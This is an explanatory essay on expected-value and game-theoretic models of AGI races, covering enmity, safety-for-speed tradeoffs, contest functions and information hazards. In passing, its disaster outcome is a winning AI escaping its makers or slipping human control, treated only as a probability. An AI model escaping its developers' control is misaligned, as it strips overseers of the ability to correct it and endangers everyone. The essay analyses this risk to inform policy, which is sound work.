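# Expected-value models of winner-take-all AI races and the risk attitudes of the racers

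## The basic race: three outcomes, their utilities and attitudes to risk

A winner-take-all race is a competition in which the first to succeed gets all or nearly all of the prize. Philosophers, economists and policy researchers use models of such races to study how companies or states might compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at most or all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence would be far more capable still. In an expected-value model, each competitor chooses how fast to go and how many precautions to take by listing the possible outcomes, putting a value on each, and weighting each value by the outcome's probability.

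The simplest version has two racers, A and B, and three outcomes: A builds a safe AI first, B builds a safe AI first, or there is a disaster, in which the winner's AI escapes its makers or otherwise ruins everyone. The prize is control, the share of influence over the future that an actor holds after the race. If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets all the control and the loser gets none.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three dangers in a contest between the United States and China: a rival may win, the competition may trigger a war, and humans may lose control of the AI. They argue that the first two are familiar from past arms races and the third is new. This risk of disaster also gives the loser a stake in the winner's precautions, since losing control of the AI in A's laboratory would ruin B as well.

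### Why the first success might bring control

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose racing, but in *Against racing to AGI* they reconstruct the argument for treating AI as this kind of prize. It starts with the claim that AGI could automate most or all work. Large groups of AGI systems working together could then speed up economic and technological progress enormously, and a large enough lead in wealth and technology would become a military lead. AI systems already help engineers build AI systems. If each generation greatly improved the next, in a feedback process known as an intelligence explosion, even a short lead might grow into a very large one. Rendall and colleagues point out that AIs could also copy themselves, and so outnumber people as well as outthink them. Some analysts worry about military uses such as finding and destroying a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers,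 or building a missile defence that no missile could get through. Either would cancel the rival's nuclear deterrent.

Such a lead, large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 definition, as quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, requires advantages "sufficient to enable [one] to achieve complete world domination". *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, adds two qualifications. First, the advantage is relative to what others have, so a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little now. Second, domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because a dominant power may also need to be safe from every present and future attack.

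In the models, a decisive strategic advantage raises the stakes and also provides the finishing line that a race needs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that nobody runs a race for gross domestic product, which has no such line. Politicians often speak as if the line exists in AI. Rendall and colleagues quote US president Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Whether the first AGI would confer a decisive strategic advantage is disputed, but the models can still take it as a premise.

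### Putting numbers on the outcomes

To compare a careful plan with a hasty one, A needs numbers. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that A prefers. The expected utility of a plan is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + p₃u₃

Expected utility theory is the view that a rational agent picks the plan with the highest sum of utilities, each weighted by its probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), it is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or how to choose means to one's ends.

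A ranking of the outcomes is not enough for this purpose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows with an example. A coin toss between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while one between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. But if the numbers represent only the order of preference, the 5 could just as well be a 10, and the second toss would then average 5 and come out ahead.

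The numbers have to capture how far apart the outcomes are, as well as their order. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring this distance with gambles. The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. Amsterdam gets a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. To place Bangkok, we find the chance of Cardiff at which a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam seems as good to the traveller as Bangkok for certain. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. If Amsterdam were instead set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have a utility of 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. The end points are as arbitrary as those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change any choice.

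A model of the race can fix two of its three utilities without loss of generality. If disaster is worth 0 to A and A's own safe victory is worth 1, the model only needs to specify how much B's safe victory is worth to A, on a scale between them. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set this value at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A rival's safe victory is then as good as one's own when e = 0 and as bad as disaster when e = 1.

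The gamble method shows how much risk a racer with a given enmity would accept. If e is 0.2, A is indifferent between a certain safe victory for B and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of its own safe victory and a 20 per cent chance of disaster. An enmity of 0.6 is much more extreme than it looks, because A would then accept a 60 per cent chance of disaster on the same terms.

Some models use other scales, but the difference can be smaller than it seems. For example, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) assigns a separate disutility to uncontrolled superintelligence, which can exceed 1, the highest value of the winner's advantage in that model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning is worth 1, losing safely 0 and disaster −4. Adding 4 to each and dividing by 5 gives utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0, which is an enmity of 0.2. A strong aversion to disaster is therefore equivalent to low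 enmity on this scale.

The method breaks down for anyone who regards disaster as infinitely bad, because even a tiny risk of it then outweighs any chance of victory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists infinite value among the main challenges to the theory, and some people might see human extinction as infinitely bad. The utilities also can't be compared between racers. A and B may both set their own victory at 1 even if one of them cares far more about the outcome, so it makes no sense to add their utilities together.

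### One racer's sum, and then the other's

A worked case needs a few more figures, all of them invented for illustration. A careful racer has a safety level of 0.9, which means that its AI, if it wins, causes no disaster with probability 0.9. A hasty racer has a safety level of 0.8. Two careful racers have equal chances of finishing first, and so do two hasty ones, but a hasty racer beats a careful one three times out of four. Write p for A's chance of finishing first, s for A's safety level and t for B's. Then

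EU(A) = p × s × 1 + (1 − p) × t × (1 − e)

Disaster contributes nothing, because its utility is 0.

If enmity is 0.2 and B is careful, A's expected utility is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.81 when A is also careful, and 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.78 when A is hasty. Haste raises A's chance of a safe victory from 45 to 60 per cent, but it lowers A's expected utility because it halves the chance that B wins safely, an outcome A values almost as much as its own victory, and raises the chance of disaster from 10 to 17.5 per cent. With enmity at 0.6, the same calculation gives 0.63 for care and 0.69 for haste, so A cuts its precautions.

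But B is making the same calculation, and A does not know what B will decide. In such cases, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, which *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines as a state in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The invented figures give these results for each combination of choices.

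| Choices | A's expected utility, e = 0.2 | A's expected utility, e = 0.6 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.81 | 0.63 | 10% |
| A hasty, B careful | 0.78 | 0.69 | 17.5% |
| A careful, B hasty | 0.705 | 0.465 | 17.5% |
| Both hasty | 0.72 | 0.56 | 20% |

At an enmity of 0.2 there are two equilibria of this kind. A does better being careful if B is careful (0.81 against 0.78) and hasty if B is hasty (0.72 against 0.705), and the same holds for B. In this trust game, both may cut safety simply because each thinks the other might, although each would prefer that both stay careful. With these figures, A will be hasty if it thinks the chance that B will be hasty is above two thirds.

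At an enmity of 0.6, haste is better for each racer whatever the other does, so both are hasty and get 0.56, although mutual care would have given each of them 0.63. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The two columns differ only in the utility of the middle outcome. In this example, care is better whatever the rival does when enmity is below 1/8, haste is better whatever the rival does when it is above 1/3, and the trust game arises in between.

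The literature contains both structures. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and the side that holds back gets 0. They ask readers not to put much weight on the numbers beyond their order. The order shows that racing is the better reply to either choice, but weighing odds would take more information. Abraham and colleagues at the RAND Corporation work with expected payoffs, and their two-country model takes one structure or the other depending on how the gain from accelerating compares with the shared harm from a risky AGI. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach an equilibrium gradually, each trimming its precautions in response to the other.

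### Attitudes to risk

The analysis so far doesn't depend on whether the racers like or dislike gambling. The standard way to define such attitudes is with a simple bet over money. Suppose you can choose either $50 for certain or a fair coin toss that pays $100 if you win and nothing if you lose. The toss pays $50 on average. A risk-neutral person is indifferent, a risk-averse person takes the certain $50, and a risk-seeking person prefers the toss.

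Expected utility theory explains the difference by the shape of the utility function. If utility is linear in money, so that u(x) = x, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 = 50, the same as a certain $50. If utility is instead the square root of the amount, the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, while the certain $50 has a utility of about 7.07 and is the better offer. The square root function is concave, meaning that it rises more slowly as the amount grows. The second $50 adds only about 2.93 to the 7.07 from the first, too little to justify risking the first to get it.

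One way to measure a person's attitude to risk is the certainty equivalent, the certain sum that the person would value exactly as much as the toss. Under linear utility it is $50. Under square-root utility it is $25, because the square root of 25 is 5, the toss's expected utility. A person with this utility function would therefore give up half of the toss's average value to avoid the risk. A risk-seeker's certainty equivalent is above the average value, at about $71 if utility is the square of the sum.

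The same bet appears in discussions of world power. *Superintelligent takeover*, Dialogue Review's magazine summary of a chapter by Bostrom, says people are wary of staking all their capital on an even chance of doubling it. Someone who stakes their entire $50 this way faces exactly the choice above. The article uses this wariness to help explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never attacked each other's territory, because each wanted what the other held but was more afraid of losing its own.

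Risk attitudes in this sense concern some quantity, such as money or control, not utility itself. An agent that maximises expected utility is by definition neutral about gambles in utility. Some philosophers doubt that the curve of a utility function can account for every reasonable kind of caution, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists risk aversion among the challenges to expected utility theory.

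### Four questions

The worked case relied heavily on assumptions, including the unexplained one that haste beats care three times out of four. A proper model needs a contest function, a rule that turns the racers' capabilities and choices into each one's probability of winning. Different contest functions may reward haste very differently.

It is also unclear what an attitude to risk would change. Every plan open to A is a gamble, so the race as described has no option like the certain $50. And the lottery used to set A's enmity already reflected whatever caution A has.

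In the example, the winner had all the control and the loser had none, so there was no need to specify how much half of it would be worth. If racers can share control, or hope to keep some after losing, the modeller has to specify whether half the control is worth half as much as all of it.

The model may also not fit the real world. Its three outcomes leave out war, the second danger that Rendall and colleagues describe, and if the first success brought only a modest or temporary lead, it would not be the prize that the utilities of 1 and 1 − e represent.

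## A first model: teams that trade safety for speed

The worked case assumed that a hasty team beats a careful one three times out of four. Armstrong and colleagues instead derive the advantage of haste from how capable the teams are and how many precautions they take. Their model appeared in October 2013 as a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and in 2016 in the journal *AI & Society*. Several later models of AI races extend it.

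### The rules of the race

A number of teams, n, compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which represents how fast it could work without precautions, given its talent, money and other resources. Capabilities are random and independent of each other, and every value between 0 and a maximum μ is equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, anywhere from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions cost speed, so the model subtracts them:

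score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. Its AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team maximises expected utility. A team's utility is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If the winner's safety level is s, the winner's expected utility is therefore s and each loser's is (1 − e)s.

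Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that enmity can be high either because the racers are already bitter rivals or because the technology is so powerful that losing is dangerous. They presume the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. But they don't expect states to take many risks to build a new fighter jet, even against a bitter rival, because losing that race would do little harm.

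The "winner-take-all" label fits the model only when enmity, e, equals 1, because losing teams get 1 − e. In *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion thread about the model, one commenter described the prize as winning everything, and another objected that the losers still get this payoff. Armstrong and colleagues do not analyze enmity above 1, where a team would prefer disaster to a rival's victory.

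The other important number is μ, which measures how much capability matters compared with precautions. If μ = 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the least capable team would gain by becoming the most capable. If μ = 10, dropping all precautions makes up only a tenth of the gap between the least and most capable teams.

### When no team knows its own capability

How careful the teams are depends on what they know. In one case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in AI research when they wrote, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat it as a lower bound, since real states probably have at least some idea of how to build a new technology.

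All the teams are in the same position, so we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level s. Each of the n teams then wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε.

The benefit is a better chance of winning. The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε. The team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length μ, whatever the best rival's capability is, so the chance of such a narrow loss is ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of se, so the expected gain is ε × se/μ.

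The cost comes when the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. Its AI is now less likely to be safe, by ε, so it loses ε × 1/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, and so s = μ/(en)

Safety can't go above 1, so all teams take full precautions whenever μ is at least en. When μ is less than en, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, this gives a safety level of 0.5. If both teams were at 0.8, a team making a small cut would gain 0.8 in expected utility and lose 0.5 for each unit of safety given up, so both would keep cutting until they reached 0.5. Each then has an expected utility of 0.25, because it wins half the time and half of its victories are safe. If both had taken full precautions, each would have had 0.5.

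### When each team knows only its own capability

In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability, x, and can choose its safety level based on x. The equilibrium is a rule that gives a safety level for every x. Armstrong and colleagues find that under this rule, safety rises in proportion to capability.

Suppose that both teams follow the rule s = kx, for some number k. A team's score is then (1 − k)x, which rises with x, so the more capable team always wins. A team with capability x wins with probability x/μ, and this is what a small cut in safety costs it per unit. The benefit of the cut is that the team overtakes rivals slightly more capable than itself. Because scores rise more slowly than capabilities, a cut of ε is enough to pass a rival who is up to ε/(1 − k) more capable, and the chance that the rival lies in that strip is ε/((1 − k)μ). Each such overtaking is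 worth kx × e. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

kx × e/((1 − k)μ) = x/μ

x and μ cancel, which leaves k = 1/(1 + e). For n teams, the same reasoning gives s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1.

So weak teams take the most risks. They rarely win, so they lose little on average by accepting a lower safety level if they do. Strong teams have more to lose, but they know that weaker rivals are choosing low safety levels, so they still give up some safety to stay ahead. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, even the most capable team possible chooses a safety level of only 0.5, which is what every team chose when none of them knew its capability, and all less capable teams choose lower levels.

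### When every team knows who is ahead

If all capabilities are public, only the top two teams matter, and Δ is the gap between their capabilities. The leader would like to use its whole advantage for precautions, but being more careful makes it easier to overtake.

Suppose that the leader's safety level is s. To win, the runner-up has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected utility would then be about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. It is indifferent when

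s − Δ = (1 − e)s, and so s = Δ/e

If the leader chose a higher safety level, the runner-up would do better to overtake, and if it chose a lower one, it would be taking avoidable risks. If the gap is at least e, the leader can take full precautions without giving any other team a reason to overtake.

For example, if e = 0.5 and Δ = 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The runner-up would then get 0.2 whether it overtook the leader or accepted defeat. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could win with a level just below 0.4 and get almost 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get by losing.

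A runner-up that is going to lose anyway is indifferent about its own safety level, so with enmity below 1 there are other equilibria, in which the runner-up is more reckless and the leader has to be less careful to stay in front. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a good reason to prefer the solution above. They add some luck to the race, which makes the equilibrium unique, and show that as the luck shrinks to nothing, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e. The runner-up's approaches (1 − e)Δ/e, which is 0.2 in the example.

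### Enmity, the number of teams and information

Armstrong and colleagues average the winner's safety over all the capabilities that the teams might have, which gives a formula for the probability of disaster in each case. Setting μ = 1 in their formulas gives these figures:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
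| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

These probabilities are very high, but they reflect the choice of μ as much as anything about AI. As μ approaches 0, capability hardly matters and the only equilibrium is for teams to take no precautions. As μ grows, the danger falls towards zero in all three cases. Armstrong and colleagues think that the technology largely determines μ, and that the best one can do is steer research towards approaches where taking risks adds little speed.

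Lower enmity always reduces the danger. It helps most when no team knows any capabilities, including its own. In that case, halving enmity removes the danger entirely for two teams. To lower enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technologies and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines a more formal method, the windfall clause, under which companies promise to donate part of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. If the winner gives away a share τ of the prize, and the companies' enmity towards the donations is d, the companies behave as if their enmity had been multiplied by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

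For example, suppose two companies with an enmity of 1 pledge half the prize to causes they like fairly well (d = 0.2). Their effective enmity falls to about 0.56. With public information and μ = 1, the probability of disaster falls from 67 to 45 per cent, and each company's expected utility roughly doubles, from 0.17 to 0.36, even after the donation. But the companies would have to trust the winner to pay, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

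More teams usually mean more danger. Without information, each team in a larger field has a smaller chance of winning, so it has less to lose by cutting safety. With public information, the gap between the top two teams tends to be smaller in a larger field. With private information, adding teams has two opposing effects. Each team takes fewer precautions when it has more rivals, but the winner is also more likely to be a strong team, and strong teams take more precautions. The second effect is larger when μ is high enough. Under the formulas, at an enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once μ is above about 3.8. The danger at that point is only about 5 per cent in either case, so this is a weak argument for splitting up AI projects.

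The most surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing. Armstrong and colleagues present this as an example of an information hazard, a case in which knowledge does harm. More knowledge doesn't always make things worse, however. In the table, public information is safer than private information when enmity is 0.5, because a leader who knows it has a large margin can take more precautions and still win. With two teams, the gap is above 0.5 a quarter of the time, and the leader then takes full precautions. Under private information, neither team in that race goes above a safety level of two thirds, because neither can be sure that its rival is far behind.

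When capability matters more, public information becomes more dangerous than private information. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, this happens once μ passes about 1.7, and at μ = 4 the probability of disaster is about 12 per cent with public information and 5 per cent with private. Under private information, a reckless team can win only if every team is weak, and with n teams the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ. Under public information, a reckless team can also win when the top two teams are close in capability, which becomes less likely only in proportion to 1/μ. At an enmity of 1, public and private information are equally dangerous up to μ = 1, and public information is more dangerous above it.

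Armstrong and colleagues cautiously suggest encouraging teams to share what they know about their capabilities when μ and enmity are both low, and to keep it secret when either is high. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust needed for an agreement.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Each team in the model chooses a safety level once and keeps it to the end. A commenter in the LessWrong thread objected that a lab might greatly increase its precautions if its leaders came to believe their current work was dangerous. The commenter therefore doubted that teams become more dangerous by learning about their own progress. The objection seems fair, since what a team learns about its progress may also alarm it.

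Other models divide the race into steps. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers need several rounds to reach the goal, and in each round they either take safety precautions or skip them to move faster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change their speed at any time, and the risk of disaster begins when the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. Firms with equal capability both pause if they are not too far above the threshold, and race if they are further above it. In the one-shot model with public information, a tie (Δ = 0) is the worst possible position because it leads to no precautions.

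The assumption that the highest score always wins also matters a great deal, because it means a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. In the model used by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a higher score only improves a team's chances of winning, and the original model is the extreme case with no luck. They find that more luck usually makes the race safer.

In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. If a reckless team builds a disastrous AI before the others finish, it counts as the winner. But a team that is behind might also cause a disaster with an experiment. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety levels. Each team then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. If the two levels are weighted equally, with no information, no luck, μ = 1 and e = 1, their formula gives a safety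 level of 0.25 instead of the original model's 0.5, which raises the probability of disaster from 50 to 75 per cent.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab hoped to gain. This weakens the argument that more teams could be safer, which relied on weak, reckless teams losing without causing harm. If each extra lab brings its own hazard, the labs may each slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

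Gan's results on openness are compatible with the information hazard because they concern a different kind of information. If every lab published all its findings about capabilities at once, no lab could get ahead, and Gan finds that the labs would slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the teams learn how capable their rivals are without becoming more capable themselves, and a team can still pull ahead by cutting safety. Gan acknowledges that real releases fall short of the ideal because they come late and labs keep some research private.

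Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every team feels the same enmity towards every other. If enmities differed, the e in Δ/e would be the runner-up's, because the runner-up decides whether to overtake. A leader who would be content for its rival to win safely would still have to cut corners if the rival felt differently. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar effect when states differ in how much they fear disaster. They expect democracies to fear it more than autocracies do, and in their model a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

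When enmity is 1, teams think disaster is no worse than defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* gives disaster a separate cost because, it argues, a model without one would treat uncontrolled superintelligence as no worse than subordination to a rival. This is true when enmity is 1, but, as the earlier rescaling showed, lower values describe teams that think disaster is worse than defeat. A team that thinks disaster is as far below defeat as defeat is below victory has an enmity of 0.5. With two such teams, no information and μ = 1, the probability of disaster is zero, compared with 50 per cent if both teams had an enmity of 1.

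## How models set the probability of winning

A contest function is a rule that turns the racers' efforts into probabilities of winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Other contest functions give weaker teams some chance, and the size of that chance affects how much a team gains by hurrying. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya compare a contest function to a production function, which turns a firm's inputs into output. A contest function differs in that its output is a set of probabilities and each contestant's effort lowers the others' chances of winning. Economists also use contest functions to study lobbying, lawsuits, sports and wars.

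### Four rules for picking a winner

A's effort is x and B's is y. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's effort is its score, c − s.

The simplest rule is that the larger effort wins, with a coin toss if the efforts are equal. A laggard then has no chance unless it can cut enough precautions to overtake, in which case it is certain to win. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that in the Lanchester equations, a standard model of military combat, the larger force also always wins, once its size is adjusted for how well each side fights.

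Gordon Tullock's ratio rule, which he proposed in 1980 for contests such as lobbying, gives A a probability of

xᵐ/(xᵐ + yᵐ)

If B makes half as much effort as A, B wins a third of the time when m = 1 and a ninth of the time when m = 3. As m grows without limit, the rule approaches one in which the larger effort always wins. Only the ratio of the efforts matters, so doubling both changes nothing. But a contestant that makes no effort is sure to lose if its rival makes any. Hirshleifer considers this a serious flaw. If neither side were fighting, either could go from an even chance to certain victory with a tiny effort, so the ratio rule never produces peace. It never produces surrender either, though both happen in the real world.

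Hirshleifer's alternative is the logistic rule, which depends on the difference between the efforts. A's probability of winning is

1/(1 + exp(−(x − y)/σ))

Here exp is the exponential function and σ measures noise, or how much luck matters. When σ is close to 0, the racer who puts in more effort almost always wins, and when σ is very large, the race is nearly a coin toss. Some papers use 1/σ instead and call it decisiveness.

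Under this rule, a laggard that gives up still has some chance of winning, so giving up can be its best choice. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the noise σ is 25 and the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it at 400 spends about 66, while the other spends nothing and still wins about 7 per cent of the time. In *The n-player Hirshleifer contest*, Ewerhart and Sun extend the rule to any number of contestants and find that at most one makes any effort unless the noise is small.

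Under the logistic rule, a little more effort raises a contestant's chance of winning most when it is level with its rival. Under the ratio rule, the gain is always largest while the contestant is still behind, and if m is 1 or less, each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before.

Luck can produce either the logistic rule or the ratio rule. Suppose each contestant's performance is its effort plus a random amount, and the best performance wins. Jia and colleagues explain that this gives the logistic rule if the random amounts follow the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve. If luck multiplies effort instead of adding to it, the result can be the ratio rule. They also note that applying the logistic rule to the logarithm of effort is the same as applying the ratio rule to effort, so the choice between the rules is partly a choice of how to measure effort. For example, a logistic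 model that measures capability by the logarithm of a lab's computing power is equivalent to a ratio model that uses the computing power itself.

The fourth approach lets success arrive at random. In Glenn Loury's patent race of 1979, a firm's effort sets the rate at which it is likely to make the discovery, and the first firm to make it gets the patent. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed the costs in 1980, so that firms pay for their effort as long as the race lasts instead of paying once at the start. If A's rate is x and B's is y, A is first with probability x/(x + y). Jia and colleagues give a more general form for contests that nobody may win:

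x/(q + x + y)

We can think of q as the rate at which something else, such as a war or a ban, ends the race. For example, suppose A's rate is 0.2 a year, B's is 0.1 and q is 0.1. Then A wins half the time, B wins a quarter of the time, and nobody wins the remaining quarter of the time.

In this kind of race, a laggard has a lower rate of success but no past progress to catch up on. If the rates stay the same, five years of work without a discovery leave both firms with the same chances of winning as at the start. Speed also helps a firm that has no rival. If A were alone and raised its rate from 0.2 to 0.4, its chance of succeeding before something stopped it would rise from 67 to 80 per cent. Under the other three rules, a lone racer always wins, so it has no reason to hurry.

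The following table compares the rules when the leader's effort is 1, with invented values for the other numbers.

| Rule | Laggard's chance with an effort of 0.5 | Laggard's chance with no effort |
|---|---|---|
| Larger effort wins | 0% | 0% |
| Ratio, m = 1 | 33% | 0% |
| Logistic, σ = 0.2 | 8% | 0.7% |
| Random arrival, q = 0.5 | 25% | 0% |

Dickson et al. (2018), in *Rent seeking incentives in share contests*, point out that Tullock's formula can be read in two ways. The 33 per cent could be a one-in-three chance of the whole prize or a guaranteed third of it. Only the first reading fits a winner-take-all race, and it is worse for a risk-averse contestant.

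### Winning and winning safely

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* applies the logistic rule to two states that each either pause, with a safety level of 1, or race, with a safety level of 0.85. Safety again subtracts directly from capability, so a state that races while its rival pauses gains 0.15 in capability relative to its rival.

Suppose that the states are equally capable. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If A races and B pauses, A's chance when σ is 0.1 is

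1/(1 + exp(−0.15/0.1)) = 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82

If σ is 0.2, the same cut in safety raises A's chance only to about 68 per cent.

But A wants to win safely, and 15 per cent of its victories would now be disasters. Its chance of winning safely is about 70 per cent (0.82 × 0.85) when σ is 0.1 and about 58 per cent when σ is 0.2.

| | Both pause | A races, σ = 0.1 | A races, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
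| A wins | 50% | 82% | 68% |
| A wins safely | 50% | 70% | 58% |
| B wins safely | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Disaster | 0% | 12% | 10% |

When σ is 0.1, racing makes A 32 points more likely to win, and about 20 of those points are safe victories. When σ is 0.2, racing adds 18 points, but only 8 are safe victories and the other 10 are victories that end in disaster. If B races too, A loses the advantage. Each state again has a 50 per cent chance of winning, but only a 42.5 per cent chance of winning safely, and the chance of disaster is 15 per cent.

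The same cut is worth much less to a state that is far ahead or far behind. Suppose that σ is 0.1 and A leads by 0.3. If both pause, A wins about 95 per cent of the time. Racing would raise this to 99 per cent but lower its chance of a safe victory to 84 per cent, so A would be worse off. If A is 0.3 behind instead, racing raises its chance of a safe victory from about 5 to 15 per cent, which is about half the 20-point gain it would get from the same cut if the states were level.

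Enmity and how quickly rivals can catch up may also affect whether a laggard takes such a gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states use technologies before learning how to make them safe, finds that when the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard often waits until it has caught up.

### Who can cause the disaster

In the models described so far, only the winner's AI could cause a disaster. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, compare this case with one in which every player's AI can. In their model, players buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Each player's probability of winning depends on performance, following the ratio rule with m = 1. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the losers get 0. If there is a disaster, each player loses d.

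If only the winner can cause a disaster, the chance of avoiding one is the winner's own safety level. If every player can cause one, every player's AI has to be safe, so the chance of avoiding disaster is the product of all the safety levels. When both states race at 0.85 in the example above, moving from the first assumption to the second raises the chance of disaster from 15 per cent to 1 − 0.85 × 0.85, or about 28 per cent, and lowers each state's chance of winning safely from 42.5 to 36 per cent.

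Winning is also worth very different amounts in the two cases. In an invented example, a careful player has a safety level of 0.9, a careless player has a safety level of 0.5, and a disaster means a loss of 2. The table omits the players' spending on computing power.

| Payoff | Only the winner can cause a disaster | Every player can |
|---|---|---|
| Careful player wins | 0.7 | −0.65 |
| Careful player loses | −1.0 | −1.1 |
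| Careless player wins | −0.5 | −0.65 |
| Careless player loses | −0.2 | −1.1 |

If only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, winning instead of losing is worth 1.7 to the careful player, because it gets the prize and also keeps a dangerous rival from finishing first. Winning leaves the careless player 0.3 worse off than losing. This fits the common argument that a responsible developer should try to win so that a reckless one doesn't. But if every player's AI can cause a disaster, beating the reckless developer doesn't make its AI safer. Winning is then worth 0.45 more than losing to either player, which is the prize multiplied by the chance that both AIs are safe.

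A laggard's reasons for caution also depend on whose safety matters. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of winning and can make its AI 10 percentage points safer. If only the winner's safety matters, this lowers the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point. If every player's safety matters and the rival's safety level is 0.5, it lowers the chance by 5 points.

Jensen and colleagues ask which player a government or a cloud provider should help by making computing power cheaper. A large enough subsidy to one player makes disaster very unlikely, whether only the winner or every player can cause one, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. With smaller subsidies, the best choice can depend on who can cause a disaster. If only the winner can, and the players disagree enough about how hard safety is, it is better to help the player who thinks safety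 is harder. This no longer holds if every player can cause a disaster. They found these results by solving the model for many sets of values and did not prove them in general.

### When it helps to know who is ahead

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager use the logistic rule to revisit whether teams are safer when they know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues had found that this knowledge could be harmful, especially when enmity was high. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that its effect on safety depends on the role of luck in the race.

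As in the earlier model, public information lets states relax if they are far apart and tempts them to cut safety if they are close. We can see how luck weakens the temptation by repeating the calculation from the no-information case for two states that know they are level and both choose a safety level s. Under the logistic rule, a small cut of ε raises a level state's chance of winning by ε/(4σ), so the expected gain is ε × se/(4σ). The cost is again ε times the state's chance of winning, or ε/2. Setting the two equal gives

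s = 2σ/e

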